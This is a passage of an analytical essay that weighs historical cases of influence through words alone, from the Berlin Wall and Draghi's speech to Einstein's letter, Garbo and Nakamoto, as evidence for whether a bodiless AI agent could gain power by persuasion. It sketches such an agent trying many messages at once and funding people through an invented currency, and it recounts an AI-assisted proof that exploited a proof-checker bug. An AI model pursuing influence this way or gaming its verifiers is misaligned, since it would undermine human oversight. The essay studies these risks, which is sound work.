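Günter Schabowski was the Communist Party chief in East Berlin and the party's spokesman. On the evening of 9 November 1989, near the end of a press conference on live television, he announced that East Germans would be able to leave through any border crossing. A reporter asked when the rule took effect. Schabowski looked through his papers and answered that, as far as he knew, it took effect immediately, without delay.

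Schabowski was wrong. The government had meant to publish the rule early the next morning, and people would still have had to apply for permission to travel. He had missed the discussion of the text, and his boss, Egon Krenz, had handed it to him shortly before he spoke.

The historian Mary Sarotte reconstructs the evening in *The Collapse* (2014). News agencies reported within minutes that the border was open. West German television, which many East Germans watched, led with the story at eight o'clock, and crowds gathered at the crossings. At Bornholmer Strasse, the officer in charge of passport control, Harald Jäger, kept telephoning his superiors for orders. They told him to let the loudest people through and stamp their passports to bar them from returning, but this encouraged the others. During one call he overheard a superior wonder aloud whether Jäger was a coward. At about half past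 eleven, with thousands of people in front of him and no useful instructions, he had his men open the gates.

Schabowski influenced Jäger through broadcasters and then through the crowd, without giving him an order or having any authority over him. People came partly because they could assume that everyone else had seen the same broadcast, which is the common knowledge that Chwe thinks coordination needs. Schabowski's standing also mattered because the announcement came from the regime. A dissident who said the same thing that evening would have brought out far fewer people.

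The Wall was already in trouble. Hungary had let East Germans cross into Austria since September, and since early November they had been able to reach West Germany through Czechoslovakia. About 70,000 people had marched in Leipzig on 9 October, and the police had not opened fire. The Soviet Union showed no sign of sending troops. If Schabowski had read his notes properly, East Germans would have queued for visas the next day. The border would probably have opened within weeks anyway, but the government would have had more control over it and might have used it to bargain with West Germany for loans. With less luck, the evening could also have ended in shooting. Sarotte argues that nobody in power planned the opening, and that it depended on decisions by people such as Jäger.

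### Draghi's promise

By July 2012 investors feared that Spain and Italy might leave the euro. They demanded high interest to lend to those governments, which made the debts harder to pay and the fear more reasonable. On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), spoke to investors in London. The transcript, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference* (2012), includes the sentence that people remember: "Within our mandate, the ECB is ready to do whatever it takes".

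Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, found that the interest rate on two-year government bonds fell by 1.07 percentage points in Italy and 1.20 in Spain over the day of Mario Draghi's speech, 26 July 2012, and the next. In announcements on 2 August and 6 September, the ECB then set out a plan to buy bonds without a fixed limit. Across the speech and both announcements, the rates fell by about 2.0 points in Italy and 2.3 in Spain, or 1.75 and 2.1 after allowing for 151 kinds of economic news. German and French two-year rates hardly moved. The economists, two of whom worked at the ECB, also used a model to estimate that cheaper borrowing would raise output after three years by 1.5% in Italy and 2.0% in Spain, though with roughly a one in five chance that the true effect was zero or negative.

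By August 2014 no government had asked the ECB to start buying under the plan, and none did in later years. The plan could work without being used because investors who know that a buyer with unlimited euros is standing by have no reason to rush to sell, and if they don't rush, the buyer doesn't need to step in. Like Schabowski's announcement, the promise came true because people acted on it.

But people acted on Draghi's promise because the ECB can create euros. Heads of government had just held their nineteenth crisis summit, and investors took little notice of its vague commitments, according to Bloomberg's *3 Words and 3 Trillion*. The same promise from a financial journalist would not have led investors to buy Spanish bonds. In this case, words replaced physical and financial work only because the ECB could plainly have done that work.

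Draghi also had help from the leaders of Germany and France, who promised the day after the speech to do everything to protect the euro area. Bloomberg describes their promise as the approval that mattered most to markets. But two-year rates had already fallen by 0.83 points in Italy and 0.77 in Spain on the day of the speech, so much of the first fall came before the leaders spoke.

Accounts differ on how far Draghi had planned his promise. None of his colleagues on the ECB's Governing Council knew it was coming, according to Reuters' *Inside Mario Draghi's euro rescue plan*, and it set off weeks of negotiation. In an interview quoted in Equitable Growth's *Leaked Geithner Files, as Quoted by Peter Spiegel*, Timothy Geithner, then the US Treasury secretary, recalled that Draghi made the remark off the cuff and "had no plan". Draghi told the Financial Times that December that the bank had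 been reflecting deeply for months. Both could be true if he had thought about the problem for months but improvised the remark. Within a week, all but one of the council had agreed that the ECB might buy bonds, which suggests that the bank might have acted that year without the speech. But Draghi's public promise made it much harder for the council to refuse.

### The four cases compared

| | Nongqawuse | Khomeini | Schabowski | Draghi |
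|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Kill your cattle, and the dead will rise | The shah must go, with no deal | You can cross the border now | The ECB will do whatever it takes |
| Channel | Word of mouth | Cassettes, telephone, foreign press | Live television | A speech to investors |
| Standing | None of her own, then the king's backing | Senior cleric, no office | Party spokesman, no authority over the border | Head of a central bank |
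| Who acted | Cattle owners, some under threat | Marchers, strikers, then armed rebels | Broadcasters, crowds, border guards | Investors |
| Already in place | Cattle disease, lost wars, other prophets | Mosque network, weak economy, sick shah | Mass protests, other routes out | Power to create euros |
| Result | About 40,000 dead | End of the monarchy | Gates open in under five hours | Two-year rates down 1.1–1.2 points in two days |
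| Likely outcome without the message | Heavy cattle losses, smaller famine | A crisis for the shah, perhaps a deal | Controlled opening within weeks | Later action, at higher cost |

### What famous cases leave out

Historians write about Nongqawuse because people obeyed her. Peires gives the five prophets of 1855 a paragraph, mainly to explain her. Nontetha Nkwenkwe, another Xhosa prophetess, attracted a following in the 1920s, and the South African government kept her in asylums from 1923 until she died in 1935. Many other prophets must have gone unrecorded, because colonial officials wrote about the ones who worried them.

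Exiles have a similar record. Bani-Sadr, who had been Iran's elected president, fell out with Khomeini, fled to France in 1981, and campaigned against the Islamic Republic from there until his death in 2021 without bringing it down. He had watched Khomeini's methods at close range, and for much of his exile he had the internet, a much better way to spread a message than the cassettes Khomeini had used.

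A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that each attempt to move a nation by words has a chance *q* of succeeding, and that *N* people try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If 5,000 people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3% when *q* is one in 1,000 and practically 100% when *q* is one in two. A historian is almost certain to find a famous success in either case, so finding one barely helps us tell which value of *q* is right. To estimate *q* we would need to count the failures, but nobody has a list of them, and it isn't clear who should be on it. Counting only the prophets active among the Xhosa in 1855 and 1856 gives a success rate of perhaps one in six, but counting every prophet in southern Africa during that century would give a much lower one.

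Still, Nongqawuse's case alone is enough to refute the claim that a person without office, money or followers can never set off a national catastrophe by talking. It also supports the weaker reading of Credit, on which a good enough speaker can acquire standing by speaking, since she won over a king. But it is unclear whether she did so by skill. Sarhili had already put more than twenty people to death for witchcraft or for breaking quarantine, and the disease had kept spreading. It broke out near his home in the month that she began to prophesy. He may have been ready to listen to anyone who promised healthy cattle.

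Comparisons within each case are more informative than the case as a whole, because they hold some things fixed. The same prophecy reached chiefdoms with healthy herds and chiefdoms with dying herds, and it was much more widely accepted where the herds were dying. Khomeini had much the same message and the same religious rank in 1970 as in 1978, but Iran had changed. Within a month of each other, politicians and a central banker promised to save the euro, and investors believed the central banker, who could create money. These comparisons are rough, since other things differed too, but they all count against the strong reading of Credit, on which words have their effect whatever the speaker's circumstances. It is also hard to separate the effect of words from that of circumstances for Hitler's oratory and for the radio broadcasts before and during the Rwandan genocide, though there economists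 can at least compare places that the speaker or the signal reached with places that it missed.

The argument about AI also depends on the speaker getting the outcome they want. Nongqawuse promised the Xhosa that they would regain their land and their dead would return, but they lost most of what they had left. Schabowski wanted to calm people down and keep his party in power, but he achieved neither. Khomeini and Draghi got roughly what they asked for, and they also had the most standing of the four. Four hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but the reason may be that a speaker with an organisation can correct course after the first message, as Draghi did in August and September and Khomeini did by telephone every day. Schabowski went home after his press conference and had no part in what Jäger decided.

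An agent that could make thousands of attempts at once might not need a high *q*. It could send different prophecies to different peoples and put its effort into whichever one caught on. But the formula assumes independent attempts, and repeated attempts on the same public affect one another. By the time a third false prophet appears, people may have become suspicious, or they may have become used to prophecy, as in Xhosaland in 1856.

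## Scientific papers, letters and memoranda that changed the world

Sarhili could test whether healthy cattle would rise from the ground only by killing his own. Readers of a scientific paper can often check its claims more easily, by redoing the calculations or repeating the experiments. When checking is easy, they need to trust the author less, so an unknown author, or one without a body, might persuade them as well as a famous one. The atomic bomb is a good test case, because several short documents preceded it and historians know roughly who read them and when.

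### Neutrons in print

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms with neutrons. Each split releases energy, but a bomb also needs each split to release enough neutrons to split more atoms. If one split leads on average to *k* more, the *m*th round has *k*^*m* splits. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, but if *k* is 2, the eightieth round alone splits about 10^24 atoms, roughly half a kilogram of uranium. All eighty rounds take about a millionth of a second.

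The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction years earlier and kept the idea secret by patenting it, according to UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was looking for the spare neutrons, not to publish any such finding. Joliot's group reported the neutrons in *Nature* in March anyway, and in April they estimated that each split released about 3.5 of them (the modern figure is about 2.5).

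Within days of Joliot's April paper, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about uranium, and George Thomson in London was trying to get a ton of uranium oxide. Joliot had not asked them to do anything. They already had their own motives and means, and they acted on the fact he supplied.

Szilard's campaign for secrecy succeeded only slowly. The American journal *Physical Review* was still printing fission research well into 1940, as JF Ptak Science Books (2008) points out. Later that year physicists began withholding their papers. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a library in Voronezh to see who had responded to a discovery he had published in 1940. He found no responses, and the Americans known for fission research had stopped publishing on it. Flerov concluded from their silence that they were secretly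 working on a bomb, and he wrote to tell Stalin.

Stalin's government started a small uranium programme later that year. Flerov's letter may not have made much difference, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported that the British thought a bomb was feasible.

### The letter Einstein signed

Szilard also tried to alert governments. At first he and two fellow Hungarians, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, wanted to keep uranium ore from the Belgian Congo out of German hands. They went to Albert Einstein because he knew the Queen of Belgium, according to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020). The plan grew into a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Szilard wrote with help from the other two and Einstein alone signed. *Time* remarks that no other signature was needed. Szilard had worried that a warning from someone as little known as he was would be ignored,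 according to Space.com's *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*.

In the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, dated 2 August 1939, Einstein warned that a chain reaction might make possible a bomb powerful enough to destroy a port. He thought the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by boat. He asked Roosevelt to appoint somebody to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and speed up the experiments. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter in person on 11 October.

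Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's standards laboratory. It agreed to spend $6,000 on materials for Szilard and his colleague Enrico Fermi, then did very little for months. In March 1940 Einstein wrote again, mentioning that Szilard would soon publish a method for setting up a chain reaction unless somebody held the paper up. This is presumably the blackmail in Space.com's headline. An author needs no physical capability to carry out a threat to publish.

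The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, calls it silly to ask whether the bomb would have come at the same time if Einstein had never been born, because nobody can know what else would have changed. He still thinks Einstein mattered less to the bomb than people suppose, and the slow progress of Briggs's committee supports him. Einstein's standing got the president's attention, but the decision that led to a bomb project came two years later and for another reason.

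### The memorandum from Birmingham

Most physicists who considered a bomb in 1939 were thinking of natural uranium, and they believed a bomb would need tons of it. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the lighter form, which splits most readily. Around February 1940 Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist at the University of Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen if somebody had a large lump of pure uranium-235. A few months earlier Peierls had openly published a theory of the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, but he had not put any numbers into his formulas, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

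Frisch and Peierls calculated that the critical mass of uranium-235 was about one pound, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*. A bomb would therefore require separating a few pounds of the metal in a factory, rather than shipping tons of it into a port. They reported the result in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, with one part for physicists and one for officials. They told the officials that the bomb would match 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They told the physicists that earlier discussions seemed to have overlooked the possibility of using separated uranium-235.

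Neither man had much standing with the government, which had kept them out of secret work on radar. Their professor, Mark Oliphant, passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist, and the committee later code-named MAUD began meeting under Thomson in April. At first it would not tell Frisch and Peierls what it was doing with their idea because of where they came from. But the physicists on the committee could follow the calculation, see which quantities were uncertain and have people measure them. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would have the explosive force of 1,800 tons of TNT and that the material could be ready by the end of 1943.

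Briggs, who received the British reports in Washington, locked them in his safe. Oliphant flew to the United States in August, found that Briggs had not even shown them to his own committee, and toured the country urging leading American physicists to act. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, had already seen a draft. On 9 October 1941, almost two years after Sachs's visit, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out what a bomb would require and promised money for this. The full production programme followed in 1942.

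According to the catalogue entry for Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*, all the histories of the period acknowledge the document's role in setting up the MAUD committee and the British and American bomb projects. A stronger reason to rank the memorandum above Einstein's letter is that it described a bomb an aircraft could carry, while the letter said that a bomb might be possible.

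There is still a good case that the letter mattered, because it kept a little money flowing to Fermi and Szilard, whose work led to the first reactor in December 1942 and then to the plutonium bomb. The memorandum was not irreplaceable either, since Peierls's formula was in print and somebody else would probably have done the calculation before long. But even a few months' delay would have meant that the war ended without the bomb, since the first test took place in July 1945 and Japan surrendered in August.

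Szilard tried again in 1945, this time to stop the Americans from using the bomb on Japan. He drafted a petition and circulated it among the project's scientists. According to the Nuclear Museum, neither President Truman nor his secretary of war saw it before Hiroshima. Szilard was better known in government by then than in 1939, but he was asking officials to give up a weapon they had almost finished, and his petition had to pass through the army that was building it.

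### What the documents left to others

The Manhattan Project, as the American programme became known, cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on factories to separate uranium-235 and reactors to make plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4%. The $6,000 that followed Einstein's letter would have paid for five to six minutes of the project's average spending from mid-1942 to the end of 1945.

 

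Physicists in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union read the same papers in 1939. The German army had some of the best German physicists working on uranium, but in 1942 it decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. Only the United States had the money, industry and safety from bombing to turn the published findings into a weapon by 1945.

Of the writers discussed here, Einstein came closest to acting by communication alone. The U.S. government refused him a security clearance in 1940, and he never worked on the bomb project. According to the Nuclear Museum, he later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Frisch and Peierls both went to Los Alamos, where Frisch ran dangerous experiments on critical masses by hand.

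### Ozone, measles and childbed fever

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom then takes part in a cycle:

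Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In a 1974 paper in Nature, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere, where it destroys ozone. The reactions leave the chlorine unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Manufacturers disputed the theory, but other chemists could test each step in a laboratory and look for the gases with balloons and aircraft. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986, and governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Other researchers were already studying chlorine in the stratosphere in 1974, so without Molina and Rowland the warning would probably have come only a little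 later.

Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet* was false. He and his colleagues described 12 children and suggested a link between autism, bowel disease and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. They wrote that they had not proved this link, but Wakefield told a press conference that parents should prefer separate vaccines. In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received MMR fell from about 91% in 1997–98 to 88% the next year, then held fairly steady. It fell to 80% in 2003–04, after newspapers took up the story in force in 2001, so journalists deserve much of the blame.

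In 2002, a Danish study of more than half a million children found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The reporter Brian Deer later showed that lawyers preparing to sue the vaccine's manufacturers had paid Andrew Wakefield, and that Wakefield's 1998 paper misreported the histories of the children it described. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, and vaccine uptake was back above 90% soon after.

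Ignaz Semmelweis was right about how doctors spread childbed fever and had excellent evidence, but few obstetricians accepted his explanation. In 1847, as a junior doctor in a Vienna maternity clinic, he suspected that doctors were carrying something from the corpses they dissected to the women they examined. He ordered staff and students to wash their hands in a chlorine solution, which he could do without persuading them. Deaths from childbed fever fell from about 18% of patients in April to about 2% in June. Other hospitals could have repeated the test for the price of some chlorine. But Semmelweis could not say what the harmful matter was, and he published no full account until 1861. He then called his opponents murderers, and he died in an asylum in 1865.

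| Document | Could readers check it? | Author's standing | Audience | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter | Only by experiment | World-famous | President of a country at peace | $6,000 at first |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum | Partly, by calculation | Low, but with a professor's backing | Government at war | Small at first, then enormous |
| Molina and Rowland's paper | Yes, over years | Academic chemists | Worried public, hostile industry | Moderate, and lower once substitutes appeared |
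| Wakefield's paper | Not by parents | Doctor in a leading journal | Anxious parents, eager press | Skipping an appointment |
| Semmelweis's findings | Yes, in any maternity ward | Junior doctor | Doctors whom he blamed for deaths | Cheap chlorine and an admission of guilt |

A claim didn't have to be checkable to succeed, as Wakefield's did, and being checkable wasn't enough to save Semmelweis's from failure. How hard it was to act on a claim and the mood of its audience better explain how quickly people responded. Wakefield's readers were already anxious and could follow his advice by staying at home, whereas Semmelweis's had to accept that they had killed their patients. But checking did affect opinion in the long run, since doctors now wash their hands and the medical profession rejects Wakefield's claim. This is only a plausible pattern because five famous documents, like the prophets,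 are a small and selected sample.

### A proof from an author without a body

Readers can check more of the work in mathematics than in any other field, so they need to take less of it on trust. In October 2026, AI systems produced proofs that changed what specialists believed.

The proofs concern 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of on-off switches and a list of conditions. Each condition lists a position for each of three switches and is met if at least one of them is in its listed position. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. With *n* switches, there are 2^*n* settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps.

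An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found a faster method on 16 October with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The company's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis independently. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a smaller factor, it is

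2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

Dividing the exponent by *n* leaves log log *n* / √log *n*, which shrinks very slowly towards zero as *n* grows and eventually drops below any *c*. With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, it is 0.97 for a million switches and still 0.66 for 2^100 switches, a number with 31 digits. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the method will never beat the standard one on practical problems.

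The result therefore influenced specialists without physically moving anything. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) or a stronger hypothesis, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Within two days of the release, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof a month later, which they developed with extensive help from ChatGPT. Nobody had ordered or paid these people to take up the work.

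### How a machine check replaces trust

Both companies released versions of their proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so the reader doesn't have to follow the steps or know who wrote them.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a chance *p* that a stranger's proof is correct. If correct proofs always pass the check and false ones pass with probability *e*, the reader's belief after a pass should be

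*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*).

At *p* = 0.001, the reader starts with the same low trust that the laboratory technician had in her email. If an expert skims the proof and would miss one false proof in 100, a pass raises the reader's belief to only 9%. A pass from a machine that would miss only one in a million raises it to 99.9%, so a good enough check can substitute for a good reputation.

Mathematicians have usually relied on reputation more than outsiders might expect. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says he starts by assuming a new proof is wrong, but admits he gave up on fully understanding some famous ones. He writes that sometimes you have to trust the authors and the people who have hopefully read the paper.

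Some trust remains necessary even with Lean. The kernel verifies the proof of the statement in the file, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is above 2. The example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code that month, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. For ETH, OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower method than its paper, but that method still refutes the hypothesis.

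The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and describes a procedure designed for proofs from untrusted authors. The reader writes the statement in their own file, and a tool called comparator confirms that the proof proves exactly that statement. Comparator builds the proof in a sealed-off environment and can check it with several independently written kernels.

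A proof checker can still accept an invalid proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. The exploit worked even against comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), though one of the outside kernels did not share the bug. Lean's developers released a fix within days. In the formula, *e* is therefore small but not zero, so a sufficiently surprising claim from a stranger still deserves further checking.

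Two of the best-known companies in the world released the ETH proofs, so they are not a clean test of whether checking can replace reputation. OpenAI also brought in three leading theorists, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, to examine its proof, for much the same reason that Szilard had wanted Einstein's signature. In their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the theorists warned colleagues that their names might appear in connection with the release, and they later asked people not to treat their involvement as certification. An anonymous proof file that passed every check would be a cleaner test. Theory suggests that specialists would come to believe it, provided that someone ran the checks.

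### Claims that need a laboratory

*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* finds Frisch and Peierls's analysis fundamentally sound but their critical mass far too low. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, around 100 times their estimate. Nobody had measured how readily neutrons split uranium-235, and the value they assumed was about eight times too high. If the proof checker Lean had existed in 1940, it could have confirmed every line of Peierls's derivation without detecting the error, because a machine can check whether conclusions follow from assumptions but not whether the assumptions are true.

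Invented data are worse, because they can look exactly like real data. The referees at *The Lancet* could not have told from the manuscript that the children's histories were wrong. Reading such a claim more carefully hardly lowers *e*, so the reader must either repeat the work or trust the person who did it. Researchers needed a national register of children to test Wakefield's claim properly, and aircraft in the stratosphere to settle Molina and Rowland's.

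An AI can convince people who distrust it by sending them a proof, because they can check it themselves. If it proposes a new drug or a bomb design, it first has to persuade someone with a laboratory that the idea is worth testing. Frisch and Peierls got their measurements because Oliphant knew both them and Tizard.

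## People who acted at a distance and were never met

Unlike Frisch and Peierls, who had Oliphant, Satoshi Nakamoto, Q and Jia Tan had nobody to vouch for them. As far as anyone knows, the people who acted on their messages never met them. An agent without a body would be in the same position. The wartime spy Juan Pujol is a partial exception, because the Germans who trusted his reports had recruited him in person.

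### Garbo's invented agents

Pujol was a Spaniard who loathed Nazism. In 1941 he offered three times to help the British, but their officials in Madrid and Lisbon turned him away each time, according to MI5's *Agent GARBO*. He then told German intelligence in Madrid that he was a fanatical Nazi with official business in London. They taught him secret writing and told him to build a network of spies in Britain. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote reports "from London" using a guidebook, some reference books and a few magazines. He had never been to Britain and made mistakes, such as telling his controller that there were men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine.

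Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, counts 39 reports that Pujol invented over nine months. One described a nonexistent convoy from Liverpool to Malta, which the German U-boat command prepared to intercept. Pujol had no government support at that point, but his wife, Araceli, helped him. According to The National Archives' *Garbo*, she delivered some of the early messages in person and helped convince the Germans that he was in England. She also found the American naval attaché who believed their story, which eventually brought Pujol to the attention of British intelligence.

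The British moved the double agent Juan Pujol to London in April 1942, gave him the codename Garbo and paired him with a Spanish-speaking officer, Tomás Harris. By 1944 the two had invented 27 sub-agents and written 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. They built the Germans' trust partly by sending them accurate information too late to be useful. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo posted a letter about a convoy painted in Mediterranean camouflage, timed to arrive when it could do no harm. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but that his last reports were "magnificent".

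The Germans should have been less impressed, because the British could safely let a spy they controlled send that letter. Suppose the Germans thought Pujol was equally likely to be genuine or controlled, and that a genuine spy had a 60% chance of sending such a report and a controlled one 50%. The letter should then have raised their confidence in him from 50% to only about 55%. They seem to have taken it at face value, as if only a genuine spy could have known about the convoy.

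The British used this trust to support the invasion of France in June 1944. They wanted the Germans to believe that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that a larger army, which didn't exist, would soon cross from south-east England to the Pas de Calais. Three days after the landings, Garbo sent a long message saying so and asked his controllers to pass it urgently to the high command. The Germans kept 21 divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August.

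Garbo had a lot of help. Other double agents and fake radio traffic supported the story. The Germans could not check it with their own spies, because the British had caught or turned all of them. British codebreakers read the Germans' messages, so the deceivers could see which lies had worked and change the rest. Tavares calls this a closed loop, and few persuaders have such access to their audience's private messages.

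Historians disagree about how much difference the message made. According to the official history of British intelligence, the divisions in the Pas de Calais might have tipped the balance in Normandy, but that doesn't tell us how many would have gone to Normandy if Garbo had kept quiet. The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier thinks the Allies could have won there without the deception. According to HistoryNet, she argues that bombing had so damaged the French transport network that the German army in the Pas de Calais could not have arrived in time anyway. The Germans had also expected the invasion in the Pas de Calais from the start, so Garbo at best reinforced what they already believed. Barbier's objections seem strong, and it takes less to keep an army where it is than to make it move.

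Garbo had more influence over what the Germans believed than over what they did. When he offered them a submarine refuelling base in Venezuela on behalf of one of his imaginary agents, they turned it down. But they never realised he was deceiving them, and they awarded him the Iron Cross in July 1944. The British gave him an MBE that December.

In September 1944 the British feared that somebody was about to expose Pujol, so he went into hiding. His deputy, a fictional Venezuelan living in Glasgow, took over the network for the last months of the case. British officers wrote the deputy's messages in English and sent them from a transmitter in their own office building. According to MI5, the Germans came to regard him as an able substitute.

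### Nakamoto's paper

On 31 October 2008, somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto sent a nine-page paper to a cryptography mailing list describing Bitcoin, a form of digital money that needs no bank. Anyone can copy a digital coin, so the system has to stop people from spending the same one twice. In Nakamoto's design, everybody keeps a copy of the same ledger, and computers compete to add the next page of payments by solving a puzzle that takes electricity to solve. The winner, called a miner, receives new bitcoins.

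A cheat who wants to rewrite an old page has to redo its puzzle and every later one, and then overtake the honest miners. If the cheat has a share *q* of all the computing power, less than half, and is *z* pages behind, the chance of ever catching up is

(*q*/(1 − *q*))^*z*.

By the formula in Satoshi Nakamoto's Bitcoin paper, an attacker who has a tenth of the computing power and is six blocks behind has a one in 531,441 chance of catching up. A reader could check this without knowing who Nakamoto was. Readers could also inspect the software, which Nakamoto released in January 2009.

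Few people responded at first, and some of them were sceptical. A few enthusiasts ran the program, and in May 2010 one of them paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. When the price peaked at about $126,000 in October 2025, all existing bitcoins were worth about $2.5 trillion, although the price has fallen by more than half several times. In 2025, researchers at Cambridge University estimated that mining used 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about 0.5% of the world's consumption.

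Nakamoto needed no money to start all this. Miners have earned about 450 new bitcoins a day since April 2024, which is $45 million a day at a price of $100,000 per bitcoin. Those bitcoins have value only because other people want them. An agent that hopes to pay people to do its physical work might therefore not have to steal the money first. But inventing a currency that people want is hard, and thousands of the cryptocurrencies created since Bitcoin are worthless.

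Nakamoto spent about two years writing code, answering emails and posting hundreds of messages. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* understates this work when it describes the achievement as the result of one forum post. Bitcoin's design also drew on earlier proposals for digital money, and somebody else might have combined them within a few years.

Nakamoto also had little say in what followed. In December 2009 Nakamoto suggested a gentleman's agreement not to mine with graphics cards, because they would shut out people with ordinary computers. Miners were using graphics cards within a year, and now they fill warehouses with machines built only for mining. In December 2010 Nakamoto publicly asked WikiLeaks not to accept bitcoins because the attention might destroy the project. WikiLeaks began accepting them six months later. By then Nakamoto had stopped writing to anyone. Analysts attribute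 about a million bitcoins to Nakamoto, worth more than $100 billion at the 2025 peak, and almost none have ever moved.

### Q

On 28 October 2017 somebody wrote on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that police would arrest Hillary Clinton two days later, which did not happen. The poster soon began signing as Q, after a type of US government security clearance, and had written nearly 5,000 posts by December 2020. The story was that President Donald Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful Satan-worshipping child abusers.

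In a March 2021 survey by the Public Religion Research Institute, 15% of Americans agreed that such a ring controlled the government, the media and the financial world. Rumours of this kind were going round before Q's first post, and some people will agree with almost anything in a survey, so the figure doesn't measure Q's influence. But thousands of followers did bring Q signs and slogans to rallies, the first large group about nine months after the posts began. Some were in the crowd that broke into the US Capitol in January 2021.

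Q gained credibility by claiming to be an insider. Several other anonymous posters on 4chan made the same claim at about the same time, but few people remember them, just as few remember the five prophets who preceded Nongqawuse. Q's posts did better partly because a few promoters began explaining them within days on YouTube and Reddit, where far more people could find them. Some promoters made a living from it. The posts were short and cryptic, so readers could work out their own meanings, and people are often more attached to ideas they have worked out than to ideas they have only read.

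Nobody has proved who wrote the posts. In 2022, two teams that compared writing styles each concluded that one man had started them and another had taken over, but both men deny it.

Q had less control over the outcome than Nakamoto did. Q mostly told people to do their own research and trust the plan, and a follower who believes that the president is in control has little reason to storm a building. Promoters and followers added their own claims, and some followers committed crimes that Q had not called for in any post. Facebook and YouTube removed much of the material in October 2020. Q stopped posting that December, apart from a few posts in 2022, but the movement continued.

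### The maintainer called Jia Tan

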